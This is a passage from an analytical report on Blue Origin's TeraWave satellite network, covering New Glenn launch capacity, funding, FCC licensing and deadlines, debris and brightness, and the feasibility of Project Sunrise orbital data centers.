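These commitments leave few New Glenn flights for TeraWave in 2027. Jack C. expects the rocket to fly less than once a month that year, so at most 11 times. If the first cargo lander, the Artemis III lander and all five launches for the uncrewed landing go ahead in 2027, at most four flights remain for Amazon, AST SpaceMobile, the Space Force and TeraWave together. NASA's plans could easily slip, which would free some rockets. Blue Origin could still keep its promise of a first TeraWave flight in late 2027, since that takes only one launch, but launching the rest of the network is a much larger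 task.

### How many launches TeraWave needs

Amazon expects its 120 new launches to carry more than 5,000 satellites, or about 42 per launch. If New Glenn carried 42 TeraWave satellites per launch, it would need 129 launches to put all 5,408 in orbit. The table also shows the number of launches needed at 20 and 60 satellites per launch.

Satellites wear out or run out of fuel, so Blue Origin would have to keep launching replacements after completing the network. If each satellite lasted seven years, the company would need to replace about 773 a year. The most New Glenn has flown in a year so far is twice, in 2025.

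| Satellites per launch | Launches to build the network | Time at 12 launches a year | Replacement launches per year | Compared with New Glenn's best year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 271 | 23 years | 39 | 19 times |
| 42 | 129 | 11 years | 18 | 9 times |
| 60 | 91 | 8 years | 13 | 6 times |

The FAA's existing review allows at most twelve launches a year, according to GeekRadar. At that rate, Blue Origin could never finish TeraWave, even if New Glenn carried nothing else. With 42 satellites per launch, it would have 3,528 in orbit after seven years, and after that new satellites would only replace old ones. With 60 per launch, the network would stop growing at 5,040.

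Blue Origin has proposed raising the limit to 50 launches a year. If it reached that rate and used half the launches for TeraWave, with 42 satellites on each, it could build the network in a little over five years. The company aims to produce enough hardware for more than 100 flights a year.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 took seven years to go from its first flight in 2010 to 18 launches in a year in 2017. If New Glenn took as long after its first flight in January 2025, it would reach 18 launches a year in 2032, and TeraWave would need all of them just to replace satellites. Blue Origin might move faster because it landed a booster on New Glenn's second flight, while SpaceX needed more than five years to land its first Falcon 9. But New Glenn flew only once in 2026, so it is not yet ahead of Falcon 9's pace.

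### Why the number per launch is uncertain

The average of 42 satellites per launch combines two rockets with different capacities. If the current New Glenn can carry 48 first-generation Leo satellites and the 9×4 can carry 70, Amazon's 120 launches would have room for 7,300 of them. The company expects to launch only a little more than 5,000 next-generation satellites, so each would take up about as much capacity as one and a half first-generation ones. The current New Glenn would then carry about 33 next-generation satellites, and the 9×4 about 48.

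If TeraWave's satellites were the same size, Blue Origin would need 164 launches of the current rocket, or 113 of the 9×4 if it was ready early enough.

Knowing the satellites' mass would narrow this range most. New Glenn's 45-ton capacity allows 750 kg per satellite if it carries 60, or 2,250 kg if it carries 20. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the rocket also has to carry the frame that holds the satellites, and the 530 km orbit is higher than those for which companies usually state a rocket's maximum load.

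A TeraWave satellite would probably be fairly heavy because it needs antennas for customers and gateways, lasers for links to other satellites, and enough solar panels to power them. SpaceX's planned terabit-class Starlink satellites weigh roughly two tons each. If TeraWave's low-orbit satellites weighed about the same, the table's top row would be more accurate than the bottom one.

The table also treats the 128 MEO satellites like the rest, although a rocket can carry much less to 8,000 km than to 530 km. At 42 satellites per launch, the MEO layer would need about three launches. If New Glenn could carry only six per launch, the layer would need 22, and the network's total would rise from 129 launches to 148.

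If the satellites lasted five years instead of seven, Blue Origin would need 26 replacement launches a year rather than 18, assuming 42 satellites per launch.

### The factory in Texas

Blue Origin plans to build a satellite factory in Hutto, near Austin, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Commits $550M to Texas Satellite Complex* (October 2026). The site is planned to have about 1.3 million square feet of space, and construction is due to start in early 2027.

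That schedule doesn't fit a first launch in the fourth quarter of 2027. The builders would have less than a year to put up the factory, and Blue Origin would still have to install machinery, train workers, and build and test satellites. Amazon announced its satellite factory in Kirkland, Washington, in October 2022 and launched the first satellites of its operational network two and a half years later, in April 2025. At the same pace, the first satellites from Hutto would launch in spring 2029.

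The first TeraWave satellites will therefore almost certainly have to be built somewhere else. Engineers often build a few test satellites by hand in an existing workshop, learn from them in orbit, and change the design before a factory starts mass production. If Blue Origin does the same, a launch in late 2027 would be a test, and regular launches would follow around 2029. But Amazon's 120 launches also begin in 2029, so the first large batches from Hutto might have to compete with Amazon's satellites for rockets.

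To complete the network in seven years, Blue Origin would need to build about 15 satellites a week. Amazon finished its thousandth satellite in October 2026, four years after announcing its Kirkland factory. The Hutto factory would need to work much faster than that to supply TeraWave.

Even so, Amazon's experience suggests that rockets are likely to limit TeraWave more than satellite production. When Amazon finished its thousandth satellite, it had fewer than 400 in orbit, and some of the others were waiting for a launch. If Blue Origin's factory also got ahead of New Glenn, the company would have paid for satellites that earned nothing in storage.

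### The money

On December 7, 2026, Blue Origin announced that it had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation of more than $140 billion. Jeff Bezos and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI took part. Bezos had been the company's only funder until then.

Bezos put in $2 billion of the money himself, which brought his total investment since 2000 to about $30 billion, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Blue Origin Raises More Than $10 Billion in First Outside Round* (2026). The other investors therefore supplied a little over $8 billion.

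Blue Origin says it will spend the money on more frequent New Glenn launches, TeraWave and Project Sunrise, but it has not said how much each will get. Its 2025 revenue was reportedly about $800 million, so it can't pay for a large network from what it earns.

The price of a New Glenn flight is a starting point for a rough estimate of TeraWave's launch costs. The encyclopedia article *New Glenn* puts it at $68 million to $110 million. Amazon's new launch contract could be worth more than $10 billion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026), which would be at least $83 million per launch. The companies have not disclosed the price.

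| Satellites per launch | Launches | Cost at $68 million each | Cost at $110 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 271 | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| 42 | 129 | $9 billion | $14 billion |
| 60 | 91 | $6 billion | $10 billion |

Launching its own satellites should cost Blue Origin less than it charges customers, especially if it can fly each booster many times. But it can't sell those launches to anyone else. At $83 million per launch, 18 replacement launches a year would cost about $1.5 billion, almost twice the company's reported revenue in 2025.

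The satellites, ground stations and customer terminals would add to this cost. In 2020 Amazon said it would invest more than $10 billion in its first network, then planned at 3,236 satellites. At the same cost per satellite, TeraWave would cost about $17 billion. That estimate is probably too low, because Amazon's costs have risen since 2020 and its satellites don't need the terabit lasers that TeraWave's do.

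The funding round could therefore pay for a factory, a first generation of satellites and many launches, but not the whole network, particularly if New Glenn and Project Sunrise take much of the money. Blue Origin would need more from Bezos, other investors or a sale of shares to the public, which Limp has described as the long-term goal. More money from Bezos is plausible, because he has funded the company for a quarter of a century and $17 billion is less than he has already spent on it.

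Amazon's investment also gives it a stake in TeraWave's success, even though TeraWave may compete with Leo. That stake might make Amazon more willing to accept some TeraWave flights among its own. However, Amazon owns only a small part of Blue Origin and all of Leo, so it has a much stronger interest in launching Leo's satellites first.

### The argument over launch supply

Events in 2026 have mostly supported Armand Musey's concern about a rocket shortage. New Glenn failed in April and exploded in May, and Vulcan failed in November. In December, Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026) still described the whole space industry as struggling with rocket supply.

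Blue Origin could buy launches from a competitor, as Amazon did when New Glenn and Vulcan were late, but that would not be quick. According to Jack C., SpaceX's backlog meant that the ten Falcon 9 launches Amazon bought at the end of 2025 had yet to begin a year later. If Blue Origin chose SpaceX, SpaceX would also be launching a rival to its own Starlink network.

TeraWave would help Blue Origin by giving New Glenn regular launches. A rocket company pays for its factories, pads, ships and staff whether it launches twice a year or 50 times, so the average cost per launch falls as launches increase. SpaceX has benefited from Starlink in the same way, and well over half of Falcon 9 launches now carry Starlink satellites. Frequent flights also reveal faults sooner and give crews practice in preparing boosters for reuse.

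This argument was stronger in January 2026, when Amazon had ordered only 24 New Glenn launches. Amazon has now ordered 144, which gives New Glenn years of work without TeraWave and already gives Blue Origin a reason to build another pad and more rockets. At 50 launches a year, Amazon's orders and TeraWave's 129 launches would take about five and a half years, not counting launches for NASA, the Space Force or replacement satellites. Blue Origin already can't meet the demand for its rockets, and TeraWave would add to that demand.

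Unlike Amazon's satellites, TeraWave's could fill a Blue Origin rocket when a customer's payload is late. Blue Origin could also launch them on the first flights of the 9×4, when the risk of failure is high and a customer might prefer to wait. SpaceX has often used Starlink satellites this way, launching them on its most heavily used boosters before asking customers to accept the same risk.

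## Licensing by the US regulator

Blue Origin needs a license from the FCC before it can sell TeraWave's service. The license would let the company operate a set number of satellites in specified orbits and transmit on assigned frequencies. Gateways and customers' terminals need separate licenses.

Governments don't assign frequencies of light, so the laser links don't need an assigned frequency. The decision therefore matters more for the promised 144 Gbps by radio than for the 6 Tbps by laser, although Blue Origin would still need radio to control the MEO satellites.

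Besides an FCC license, Blue Origin would need permission from each foreign country where it wanted customers, so its promise of service anywhere on Earth depends on those approvals. The FCC has heard complaints that American operators face barriers abroad, and in March 2026 it asked whether foreign operators' access to the US should depend on how their home countries treat American operators. It has put off a decision.

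The license also doesn't settle who has priority internationally. According to the space news site Payload, the ITU decides that, while the FCC decides priority within the US, including for foreign networks that serve American customers. A company can't apply to the ITU itself, so its government files on its behalf. An operator that files later generally has to coordinate with those that filed earlier.

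### Where the application stands

The FCC accepted TeraWave's application (file number SAT-LOA-20260120-00033) on February 27, 2026, 37 days after Blue Origin filed it. Anyone could then comment or petition the FCC to deny it. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) shows the usual timetable: 30 days for comments and petitions, 10 more for the applicant's response and another seven for final replies. For TeraWave, that would have put the deadline for petitions around March 30 and the deadline for final replies in mid-April.

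There is no known petition against TeraWave, reply from Blue Origin or decision by the FCC. The last known FCC record that names the network is the acceptance notice of February 27, so the application still appears to be pending as of early December 2026.

A wait of more than ten months isn't unusual. Logos Space Services waited 15 months for permission to launch 4,178 satellites, and Amazon waited more than four years for its second-generation network. But the FCC can move faster. SpaceX applied to launch its computing satellites nine days after Blue Origin filed for TeraWave, and the FCC approved them in November 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

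The FCC could also approve only part of the network. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) allowed SpaceX another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred its decision on 14,988 more.

### Processing rounds

Networks that use the same frequencies can interfere with one another. Under the rules in force when Blue Origin applied, the FCC normally considered applications for the same band together in a processing round. Networks in the same round have equal rights. A network from a later round must reach an agreement with those from earlier rounds or show that it won't cause them harmful interference.

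Blue Origin asked the FCC to excuse TeraWave from this procedure. The last round for TeraWave's customer frequencies had closed in 2021, so without a waiver the application would probably have had to wait for a new round. GeekWire reported that Blue Origin wanted its waivers to get TeraWave started quickly. According to Via Satellite, the company argued that it had designed the network to share spectrum and that TeraWave would not keep other operators out of the band.

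The argument has some physical basis, because antennas at these frequencies have narrow beams, about 1 degree wide for a half-meter dish at 40 GHz. Suppose a rival had 15,000 satellites at a similar height, spread evenly over the sky, and one interfered only when it appeared within 2 degrees of the TeraWave satellite that a terminal was using. A rival satellite would be that close about 8 percent of the time. The terminal could often avoid this by switching to another TeraWave satellite. Switching would be harder for a customer who needed three satellites at once to get 144 Gbps, since at least one of the three would have a rival nearby more than a fifth of the time.

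The FCC has become more willing to grant such waivers. In 2020 it refused Amazon a waiver and put the company's first network in that year's round. In January and February 2026 it granted waivers to SpaceX, Logos and Amazon, but each had to join a future round for the bands concerned. The waivers let the companies start sooner but did not exempt them from the system of priority.

On June 5, 2026, the FCC opened new rounds with a deadline of July 6. They cover TeraWave's Ka-band control links and all the frequencies it would use for customers, but not its E-band links to gateways. The FCC left out companies with a pending waiver request unless they asked to join by the deadline. Blue Origin has not said publicly whether it asked to join.

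If Blue Origin joined the round, TeraWave would have the same rights in the Q/V-band as SpaceX's 7,500 additional satellites and Logos's network. If not, TeraWave might have to give way to both. Either way, it would rank behind SpaceX's first 7,500 second-generation satellites and Amazon's second-generation network, which belong to earlier rounds.

No objection to TeraWave's waiver has surfaced, but astronomers have opposed a similar one for Project Sunrise. The American Astronomical Society (2026) asked the FCC not to grant that waiver before studying how the satellites' combined emissions would affect radio telescopes.

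In *When the Assembly Line Breaks Down* (2026), James Dunstan of the think tank TechFreedom argues more broadly that without strict deadlines, "paper applications" will delay genuine ones and undermine the rules for sharing spectrum. Caleb Henry of Quilty Space had already called TeraWave a paper constellation. The planned factory and the money Blue Origin raised in December make that label less apt than it was in January, but the company has not yet launched a satellite for the network.

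### The deployment deadlines

Under the rules in force when Blue Origin applied, an operator must have half its satellites working in orbit within six years of receiving its license and the rest within nine. The FCC notice lists several waivers that Blue Origin wants for TeraWave, but no waiver of these deadlines. The company did ask the FCC to waive them for Project Sunrise.

If the FCC approved TeraWave in January 2027, Blue Origin would need 2,704 satellites in orbit by January 2033 and all 5,408 by January 2036. At 42 satellites per launch, meeting the first deadline would take 65 launches. With launches starting in late 2027, that is about 13 a year for TeraWave alone, above the FAA's current limit of 12 New Glenn flights a year. Meeting the second deadline would then take about 21 launches a year for three years, not counting replacement satellites.

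The deadlines count from the date of the license, so a slow decision would give Blue Origin more time to repair its launch pad and build rockets. The wait becomes a problem as the planned first launch in late 2027 approaches, although the company could seek an experimental license for a few test satellites.

### What happened when Amazon fell behind

Amazon received its first license on July 30, 2020, and had to deploy 1,616 satellites, half its network, by July 30, 2026. As of January 2026, it had launched 180 and expected to reach about 700 by the deadline. It blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather, technical problems and government launches that took precedence. Amazon asked the FCC for two more years or a waiver.

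Under the normal rule, Amazon could have kept only the satellites it had in orbit on the deadline. SpaceX was willing to let Amazon launch the rest, but wanted the FCC to move them to a new processing round. SpaceX argued that other operators had planned on the FCC enforcing its deadlines, and that late satellites would change the interference those operators faced.

The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) sets out the compromise of June 5. Amazon may continue launching, but satellites that were not working by July 30, 2026 lose the priority of their original rounds until March 30, 2028. They can regain it earlier if Amazon gets half the network working before then, or on October 30, 2027 if Amazon certifies that it has built enough satellites to reach half and bought the launches for them.

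The FCC stripped Amazon of its spectrum priority, except for satellites already working by the deadline. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) is too broad in describing the loss without this exception. Amazon also had to forfeit a bond, a sum of money that operators pledge when they receive a license. Under those rules the bond was at most $5 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that Amazon had invested.

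The final deadline of July 30, 2029 still applies, and if Amazon misses it, the FCC will limit the network to the satellites working on that date. Jewett reported that Amazon had just over 400 satellites in orbit in late November 2026. To finish on time, it would have to launch almost 90 a month, about four times its average since January.

The FCC might not be as lenient with TeraWave as it was with Amazon. The agency accepted that a shortage of rockets was different from hoarding spectrum, but Blue Origin makes its own rockets, so it would find it harder to blame delays on someone else. The FCC also wanted a second company to offer American households broadband from low orbit. TeraWave isn't meant for households, so Blue Origin would need a different public-interest argument.

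### The new rules of July 2026

On July 22, 2026, the FCC voted to replace its satellite licensing rules. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) describes a "default to yes", under which the agency presumes that an application that complies with the rules is in the public interest. Within 30 days of receiving an application, the FCC must publish it for comment or tell the applicant what is missing. If it hasn't acted 60 days after the comment period ends, it must explain why.

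TeraWave would not fully benefit from this presumption, because the FCC will still look closely at waiver requests and at frequencies that need coordination with federal agencies. Blue Origin has asked for several waivers, and the government also uses the company's S-band control frequencies. However, the new rules let the FCC grant a license on the condition that the company completes federal coordination afterward, which could shorten the wait.

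Processing rounds become optional, which is the biggest change for TeraWave. Windows for the Ku-, Ka-, Q- and V-bands will open every January 1 and close on October 31. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* compares the two routes operators can now take.

| | Rules when Blue Origin applied | New rules, in a round | New rules, outside a round |
|---|---|---|---|
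| Priority over later networks | Yes, for networks in a round | Yes | No |
| Bond | Up to $5 million | $10 million, falling to zero at 90% deployed | None |
| Deadlines | Half in 6 years, all in 9 | Half in 6 years, all in 9 | Longer, based on the ITU's |
| Penalty for missing the six-year deadline | No further satellites, unless the FCC grants a waiver | Possible loss of priority | Does not apply |

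The ITU requires an operator to put its first satellite into use within seven years of its filing and to complete the network within 14. SpaceX's deadlines for its computing satellites fit that pattern, with the first due by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. On a similar schedule, TeraWave would need an average of about ten launches a year, plus launches for replacement satellites, a much more realistic rate for New Glenn.

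The disadvantage is that TeraWave would have to operate compatibly with every later network as well as every earlier one. This is a serious problem for a company that promises customers reserved speeds, because a new rival could reduce the capacity it has already sold. The $10 million bond is unlikely to determine Blue Origin's choice, since it is less than a thousandth of the network's probable cost. The company has to weigh protection from interference against its confidence in New Glenn.

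Blue Origin may not have a free choice for its existing application, because that depends on the FCC's transition rules for cases filed under the old system. It could instead file again in 2027, but TeraWave would rank behind any network that joined the June and July 2026 rounds.

The FCC also voted on its rules for environmental review, according to reports on October 1, 2026. The agency has long exempted most satellite licenses from detailed environmental assessment, and in 2025 it asked whether to exclude satellites entirely because they operate outside US territory. A full exclusion would barely change how the agency handles TeraWave, but opponents would find it harder to demand a study of pollution from satellites that burn up in the atmosphere.

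### Collisions and disposal

Advanced Television's *Blue Origin to build TeraWave constellation* (2026) pointed out that TeraWave's low satellites would fly close to Starlink's. According to SpaceNews, Starlink's satellites orbit at about 480 to 550 km, a range that includes all of TeraWave's low orbits. In January 2026 SpaceX said it would lower about 4,400 satellites from around 550 to 480 km during the year. This should leave more room at TeraWave's altitudes, but Blue Origin's satellites would still have to cross the lower Starlink orbits on their way up and down.

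Blue Origin filed a technical annex with its application, but its specific promises on debris and brightness have not been widely reported. At a minimum, the FCC's general standards require an operator to show that each satellite has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an object 10 cm or larger over its whole time in orbit.

That limit applies to each satellite, however large the network. If all 5,280 low satellites just met it, Blue Origin could expect about five collisions per generation of satellites. The real risk should be lower, because working satellites can steer out of the way. The FCC lets operators count a satellite's collision risk as zero while it can do so. The danger comes mainly from satellites that fail, and if 1 percent of the low satellites did, about 53 would be drifting through some of the busiest orbits.

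The thin air at 530 km would eventually bring those satellites down. This takes longest when the Sun is least active, because the upper atmosphere is then thinner. SpaceX estimated that a dead satellite would then take more than four years to fall from 550 km, but only a few months from 480 km. The next quiet period should come around 2030, when Blue Origin hopes to be launching in large numbers. The FCC requires operators to remove satellites in low orbits within five years of the end of their missions, so a failed TeraWave satellite might only narrowly meet that rule.

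The 128 MEO satellites will orbit too high for air resistance to bring them down. One at 8,000 km would have to slow down by about 1.1 km per second to fall into the atmosphere, roughly eight times as much as one at 530 km. Blue Origin might instead move old satellites to an unused orbit, where they would remain indefinitely. It would have to choose that orbit carefully, because GPS and Europe's Galileo navigation satellites fly within the range of heights planned for TeraWave.

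Satellites that burn up leave metal in the upper atmosphere. The American Astronomical Society warned in its comments on Project Sunrise that aluminum oxide particles could affect clouds and the Earth's heat balance. If TeraWave's low-orbit satellites lasted seven years, about 750 would burn up each year. Judging from New Glenn's capacity, each may weigh 750 to 2,250 kg, for a total of roughly 570 to 1,700 tons a year.

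Some pieces might also reach the ground. The FCC allows each satellite at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty. If all 5,280 satellites were at that limit, there would be about one casualty, on average, for every two generations of satellites. The society raised this problem about Project Sunrise, arguing that the FCC had not designed its safety thresholds for so many re-entries. The same reasoning applies to TeraWave, though it would have only about a tenth as many satellites.

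### Brightness

A satellite is visible when it is in sunlight and the observer is in darkness. A satellite directly overhead at 530 km enters the Earth's shadow when the Sun is about 23 degrees below the observer's horizon. Astronomers consider the sky fully dark at 18 degrees, so TeraWave's low satellites would mostly interfere with observations near the start and end of the night. The problem lasts longer in summer, and in London in June satellites overhead would stay lit all night because the Sun never reaches 23 degrees below the horizon.

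This is a milder problem than the one astronomers expect from Project Sunrise, whose satellites would follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time. At 8,000 km, a TeraWave satellite overhead would stay lit until the Sun was 64 degrees below the horizon, which at many observatories means most or all of the night. But the MEO layer would have only 128 satellites, and at that distance each would look about 230 times fainter than an identical one at 530 km. They would probably be too faint for the naked eye but could still leave streaks in images from large telescopes.

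Astronomers recommend that low-orbit satellites be fainter than magnitude 7, just beyond what the naked eye can see. Blue Origin has not publicized the size, surface or orientation of TeraWave's satellites, which affect whether they would meet that target. The American Astronomical Society says that design changes by some operators have reduced the harm to astronomy but not eliminated it. The FCC has directed some companies to sign coordination agreements with the US National Science Foundation, and it could make such an agreement a condition of TeraWave's license.

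## TeraWave and data centers in orbit

In January 2026 there was little direct evidence that TeraWave was groundwork for computing in space. Jeff Bezos told a technology conference in Italy in October 2025 that data centers in orbit would be the "next step" in moving industry off the Earth. He predicted that they would cost less than data centers on the ground "in the next couple of decades", according to GeekWire. This shows his interest, but the timetable is slow compared with the life of a TeraWave satellite, since one launched in 2027 would probably wear out by the mid-2030s.

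On the day of the announcement, Eric Berger of Ars Technica, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Another Jeff Bezos company has announced plans to develop a megaconstellation* that Blue Origin had begun preliminary work on orbital data centers. He thought the company might eventually combine parts of that work with TeraWave and Amazon Leo, but his main explanation for TeraWave was that AI data centers and other large customers needed to move more data.

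Blue Origin gave much the same explanation and mentioned only data centers on the ground. In January, there was public evidence that the company was exploring computing in orbit, but not that it was building TeraWave for that purpose.

### The Project Sunrise application

Blue Origin applied to the FCC for Project Sunrise on March 19, 2026, eight weeks after announcing TeraWave. The company's *Application* (2026) presents the system of up to 51,600 satellites as extra AI capacity that needs no land, water or grid power.

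All the satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits at 500 to 1,800 km. The gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swivels a tilted orbit. At the right tilt, from about 97 degrees at 500 km to 104 degrees at 1,800 km, the orbit swivels by one degree a day and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. Sunrise's satellites would follow the line between day and night, in almost constant sunlight. During part of the year, the lowest would spend up to about 23 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries or have to pause their work. Those above about 1,400 km would never enter the shadow.

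Each orbital plane would hold about 300 to 1,000 satellites, which implies between 52 and 172 planes. Lasers would carry data between satellites. Blue Origin plans to send data to the ground by "routing traffic through its TeraWave system and other mesh backhaul networks". The satellites would use radio only for control.

The company asked the FCC to waive the six- and nine-year launch deadlines. It argued that the deadlines exist to stop operators from hoarding spectrum, and that it can't do so with Sunrise because it claims no priority over other users. Blue Origin also asked the FCC to waive the rule that applications must be complete, because it was still developing the satellite's design and its plan for limiting debris.

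isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race* noted that the company disclosed almost nothing about the satellites themselves. Their mass and power, which largely determine the system's cost, remain unknown. The application gives New Glenn's capacity as 70 metric tons, which matches the planned 9×4 version rather than the rocket that has flown.

### How far Sunrise supports the January reading

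Berger's sources were right that Blue Origin was working on data centers in orbit, and the company does intend TeraWave to carry their data. The application is weaker evidence of why Blue Origin designed TeraWave, because a network built for customers on the ground would be just as useful to a later project in space. Blue Origin also allowed for other networks to carry Sunrise's data. In March it was still working out the basic design of the computing satellites, though it had already given the FCC TeraWave's orbits, frequencies and number of satellites.

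GeekWire found that Blue Origin was advertising for a director of commercial sales for data center markets. The job could be related to Sunrise, but TeraWave also needs someone to sell links to data centers on the ground.

Blue Origin probably saw orbital data centers as one possible use of TeraWave from the start, but the available evidence doesn't support the claim that they were its real purpose.

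### What TeraWave could carry for Sunrise

If Sunrise used the MEO layer's entire maximum capacity of 768 Tbps, each of its 51,600 satellites would get about 15 Gbps, and no capacity would be left for customers on the ground.

Sunrise would have about 403 computing satellites for each MEO satellite, too many for each to have its own laser link upward. It would need to collect data over its own laser links and pass it to TeraWave at fewer points. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, assumes a similar arrangement, with a few gateway satellites handling traffic between the computing satellites and the ground.

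TeraWave could connect to Sunrise by laser more easily than to most sites on the ground, because Sunrise would be above the weather. Blue Origin could bring the data down wherever the sky was clear and fiber was available.

Whether 15 Gbps is enough depends on the job. Suppose a satellite uses 100 kilowatts (kW) to run a language model, about as much power as one modern rack of AI chips uses, and produces a million tokens, or word fragments, per second. At about four bytes per token, it would send 32 megabits per second, less than a four-hundredth of its share. Even if the questions it received were ten times as long as its answers, the link would have plenty of room.

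If all 51,600 Sunrise satellites sent only text answers, together they would need about 1.7 Tbps, less than a third of the 6 Tbps that each of TeraWave's 128 MEO satellites can carry. This is evidence that Blue Origin didn't size TeraWave for Sunrise, although generating video would take much more capacity.

Jobs that start with a large amount of data on the ground are less suited to orbital data centers. Sending a petabyte to one satellite at 15 Gbps would take more than six days. But a new one-terabyte AI model would take about nine minutes to send, and the satellites could then copy it to one another.

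### Answering queries and training models

Inference is the work of running a finished AI model. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) writes that inference in orbit could be cost-effective if each satellite can handle its queries alone. Serving many users quickly with a model that has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, now takes a handful of server racks. He expects more efficient chips to let one satellite do this, but larger models could again need more than one satellite.

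Training is much harder to move into orbit because thousands of racks have to work together. In the usual method, each group of chips processes part of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups then have to average their results before the next step.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of 100 kW each, flying a few hundred meters apart. He splits each network in half and asks how much data can cross between the halves per second. The satellites' laser links carry 100 Gbps, as on Starlink. He considers satellites arranged in a flat sheet and in a cube.

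| | Racks on the ground | Satellites in a cube | Satellites in a sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data crossing between halves, terabytes per second | 28,800 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Delay across the network, millionths of a second | 4 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Training speed, billion billion operations per second | 2,000 | About 5 | About 1 |

The last row follows from Van Berkel's estimate that training a trillion-parameter model takes about 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses between the halves. The chips limit training speed on the ground, but the links would limit it in orbit, where the cube would be about 400 times slower. As a rough indication, he says training would cost more than 100 times as much. He thinks even ten years may be too optimistic for competitive training of the largest models in orbit.

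The result depends heavily on link speed. Google has proposed links of up to 10 Tbps between satellites that fly close together. In van Berkel's model, links that fast would raise the cube's speed to about a quarter of the ground network's, although he expects the longer delays to remain a handicap.

Sunrise's layout doesn't seem suited to such links. If its satellites were evenly spaced around each plane, neighbors would be about 43 to 170 km apart. Google chose short distances because a link's maximum speed falls with the square of the distance. Blue Origin could fly its satellites in tight clusters, but the application doesn't describe any.

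Better training methods might also narrow the gap. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that avoids the constant averaging to which Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative. Groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, which cut communication about 500-fold in the original experiments. The models in those experiments had at most 400 million parameters, so the results don't show that the method would work as well for a model with a trillion. For now, inference is the more realistic use for Sunrise.

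### Power and heat

A solar panel in constant sunlight in orbit receives about five times as much energy in a year as one lying flat in a sunny desert. A solar-powered data center on the ground would need batteries or the grid at night.

Van Berkel assumes that panels produce 400 watts per square meter, so 100 kW would take 250 square meters. Turyshev calculates 564 square meters for the same computing power because he also counts the power used by the rest of the satellite, battery charging and the gradual aging of the panels. His figure is the better estimate for a working satellite.

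Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. In Smith (2026), *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the explanation for why these satellites need no cooling water is that space is so cold. But a vacuum is also a good insulator, as in a thermos flask. With no air or water to carry the heat away, a satellite can only radiate it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of

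*P* = 2 *ε σ A T*⁴

where *A* is the panel's area, *T* its temperature in kelvin, *ε* how well its surface radiates (at most 1) and *σ* a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, with *ε* at 0.9, this comes to about 0.8 kW per square meter. A 100 kW satellite would need a radiator of about 120 square meters, roughly half a tennis court.

Turyshev's base case has 250 square meters of "effective" radiator per 100 kW, which is almost the same answer if he counts both sides. Van Berkel's assumptions give only 47 square meters because his radiator runs at 370 kelvin, a temperature Elon Musk has given for AI chips. A hotter radiator can be much smaller, since the heat it sheds rises with the fourth power of temperature. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and van Berkel leaves out the sunlight that the radiator absorbs, so his figure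 is best read as a lower limit.

Cooling computers in orbit is possible but adds weight, and heat already limits small ones there. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite, to show that heat and available energy determined how much of its computing power the satellite could use. In another test, overheating interrupted an AI model that was interpreting images, so the software had to save its work and resume later. A large satellite designed around its radiator should do better, but its operator would still have to schedule jobs around temperature and battery charge.

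### Radiation and replacement

Ordinary AI chips may survive in low orbit. According to van Berkel, Google put one of its own chips in a proton beam and estimated that the chip would receive about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum. Google considered the five-year total of 750 rad acceptable. That much shielding weighs 27 kg per square meter.

That estimate applies only to some of Sunrise's orbits. Google's design would fly at about 650 km, while Sunrise would extend to 1,800 km, where radiation from the inner belt becomes significant. The satellites that avoid the Earth's shadow would therefore receive more radiation.

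On the ground, a technician can replace a broken server the same day. Turyshev assumes that nobody repairs satellites in orbit, so the operator needs spares and has to launch replacements. He therefore judges a system by the years of computing it delivers rather than the number of chips it starts with.

Many of the chips in an orbital data center would be out of date after five years anyway, so its short life matters more for the rest of the equipment. Van Berkel estimates that building a one-gigawatt (GW, a million kW) data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion, including $26 billion to $40 billion for electrical equipment, cooling, land and construction. Much of that can serve several generations of chips. In orbit, the panels, radiators and structure burn up with the old chips, and the operator has to build and launch replacements.

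### What computing in orbit would cost

In its application, Blue Origin claims that constant sunlight and the absence of land costs "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity", but it gives no figures. Van Berkel estimates that energy for a 1 GW data center on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year. Over five years, free sunlight would save $3 billion, or 5 to 9 percent of what the data center cost to build. Orbital computing therefore has to save money on construction as well as electricity.

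Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tests whether it can. In its simplest form, his condition is

(*L* + *B*) × *m* ≤ *C*

where *L* is the cost of launching a kilogram, *B* the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, *m* the mass needed for each kW of computing and *C* the cost of the equivalent infrastructure on the ground. He sets *C* at $10,000 to $40,000 per kW and *m* at about 40 kg. Launching and building the satellites then has to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The launch alone costs about $3,400 on a Falcon 9, at SpaceX's public price. The break-even figure is also generous to orbital computing, because it leaves out links to the ground, operations, idle time and early failures.

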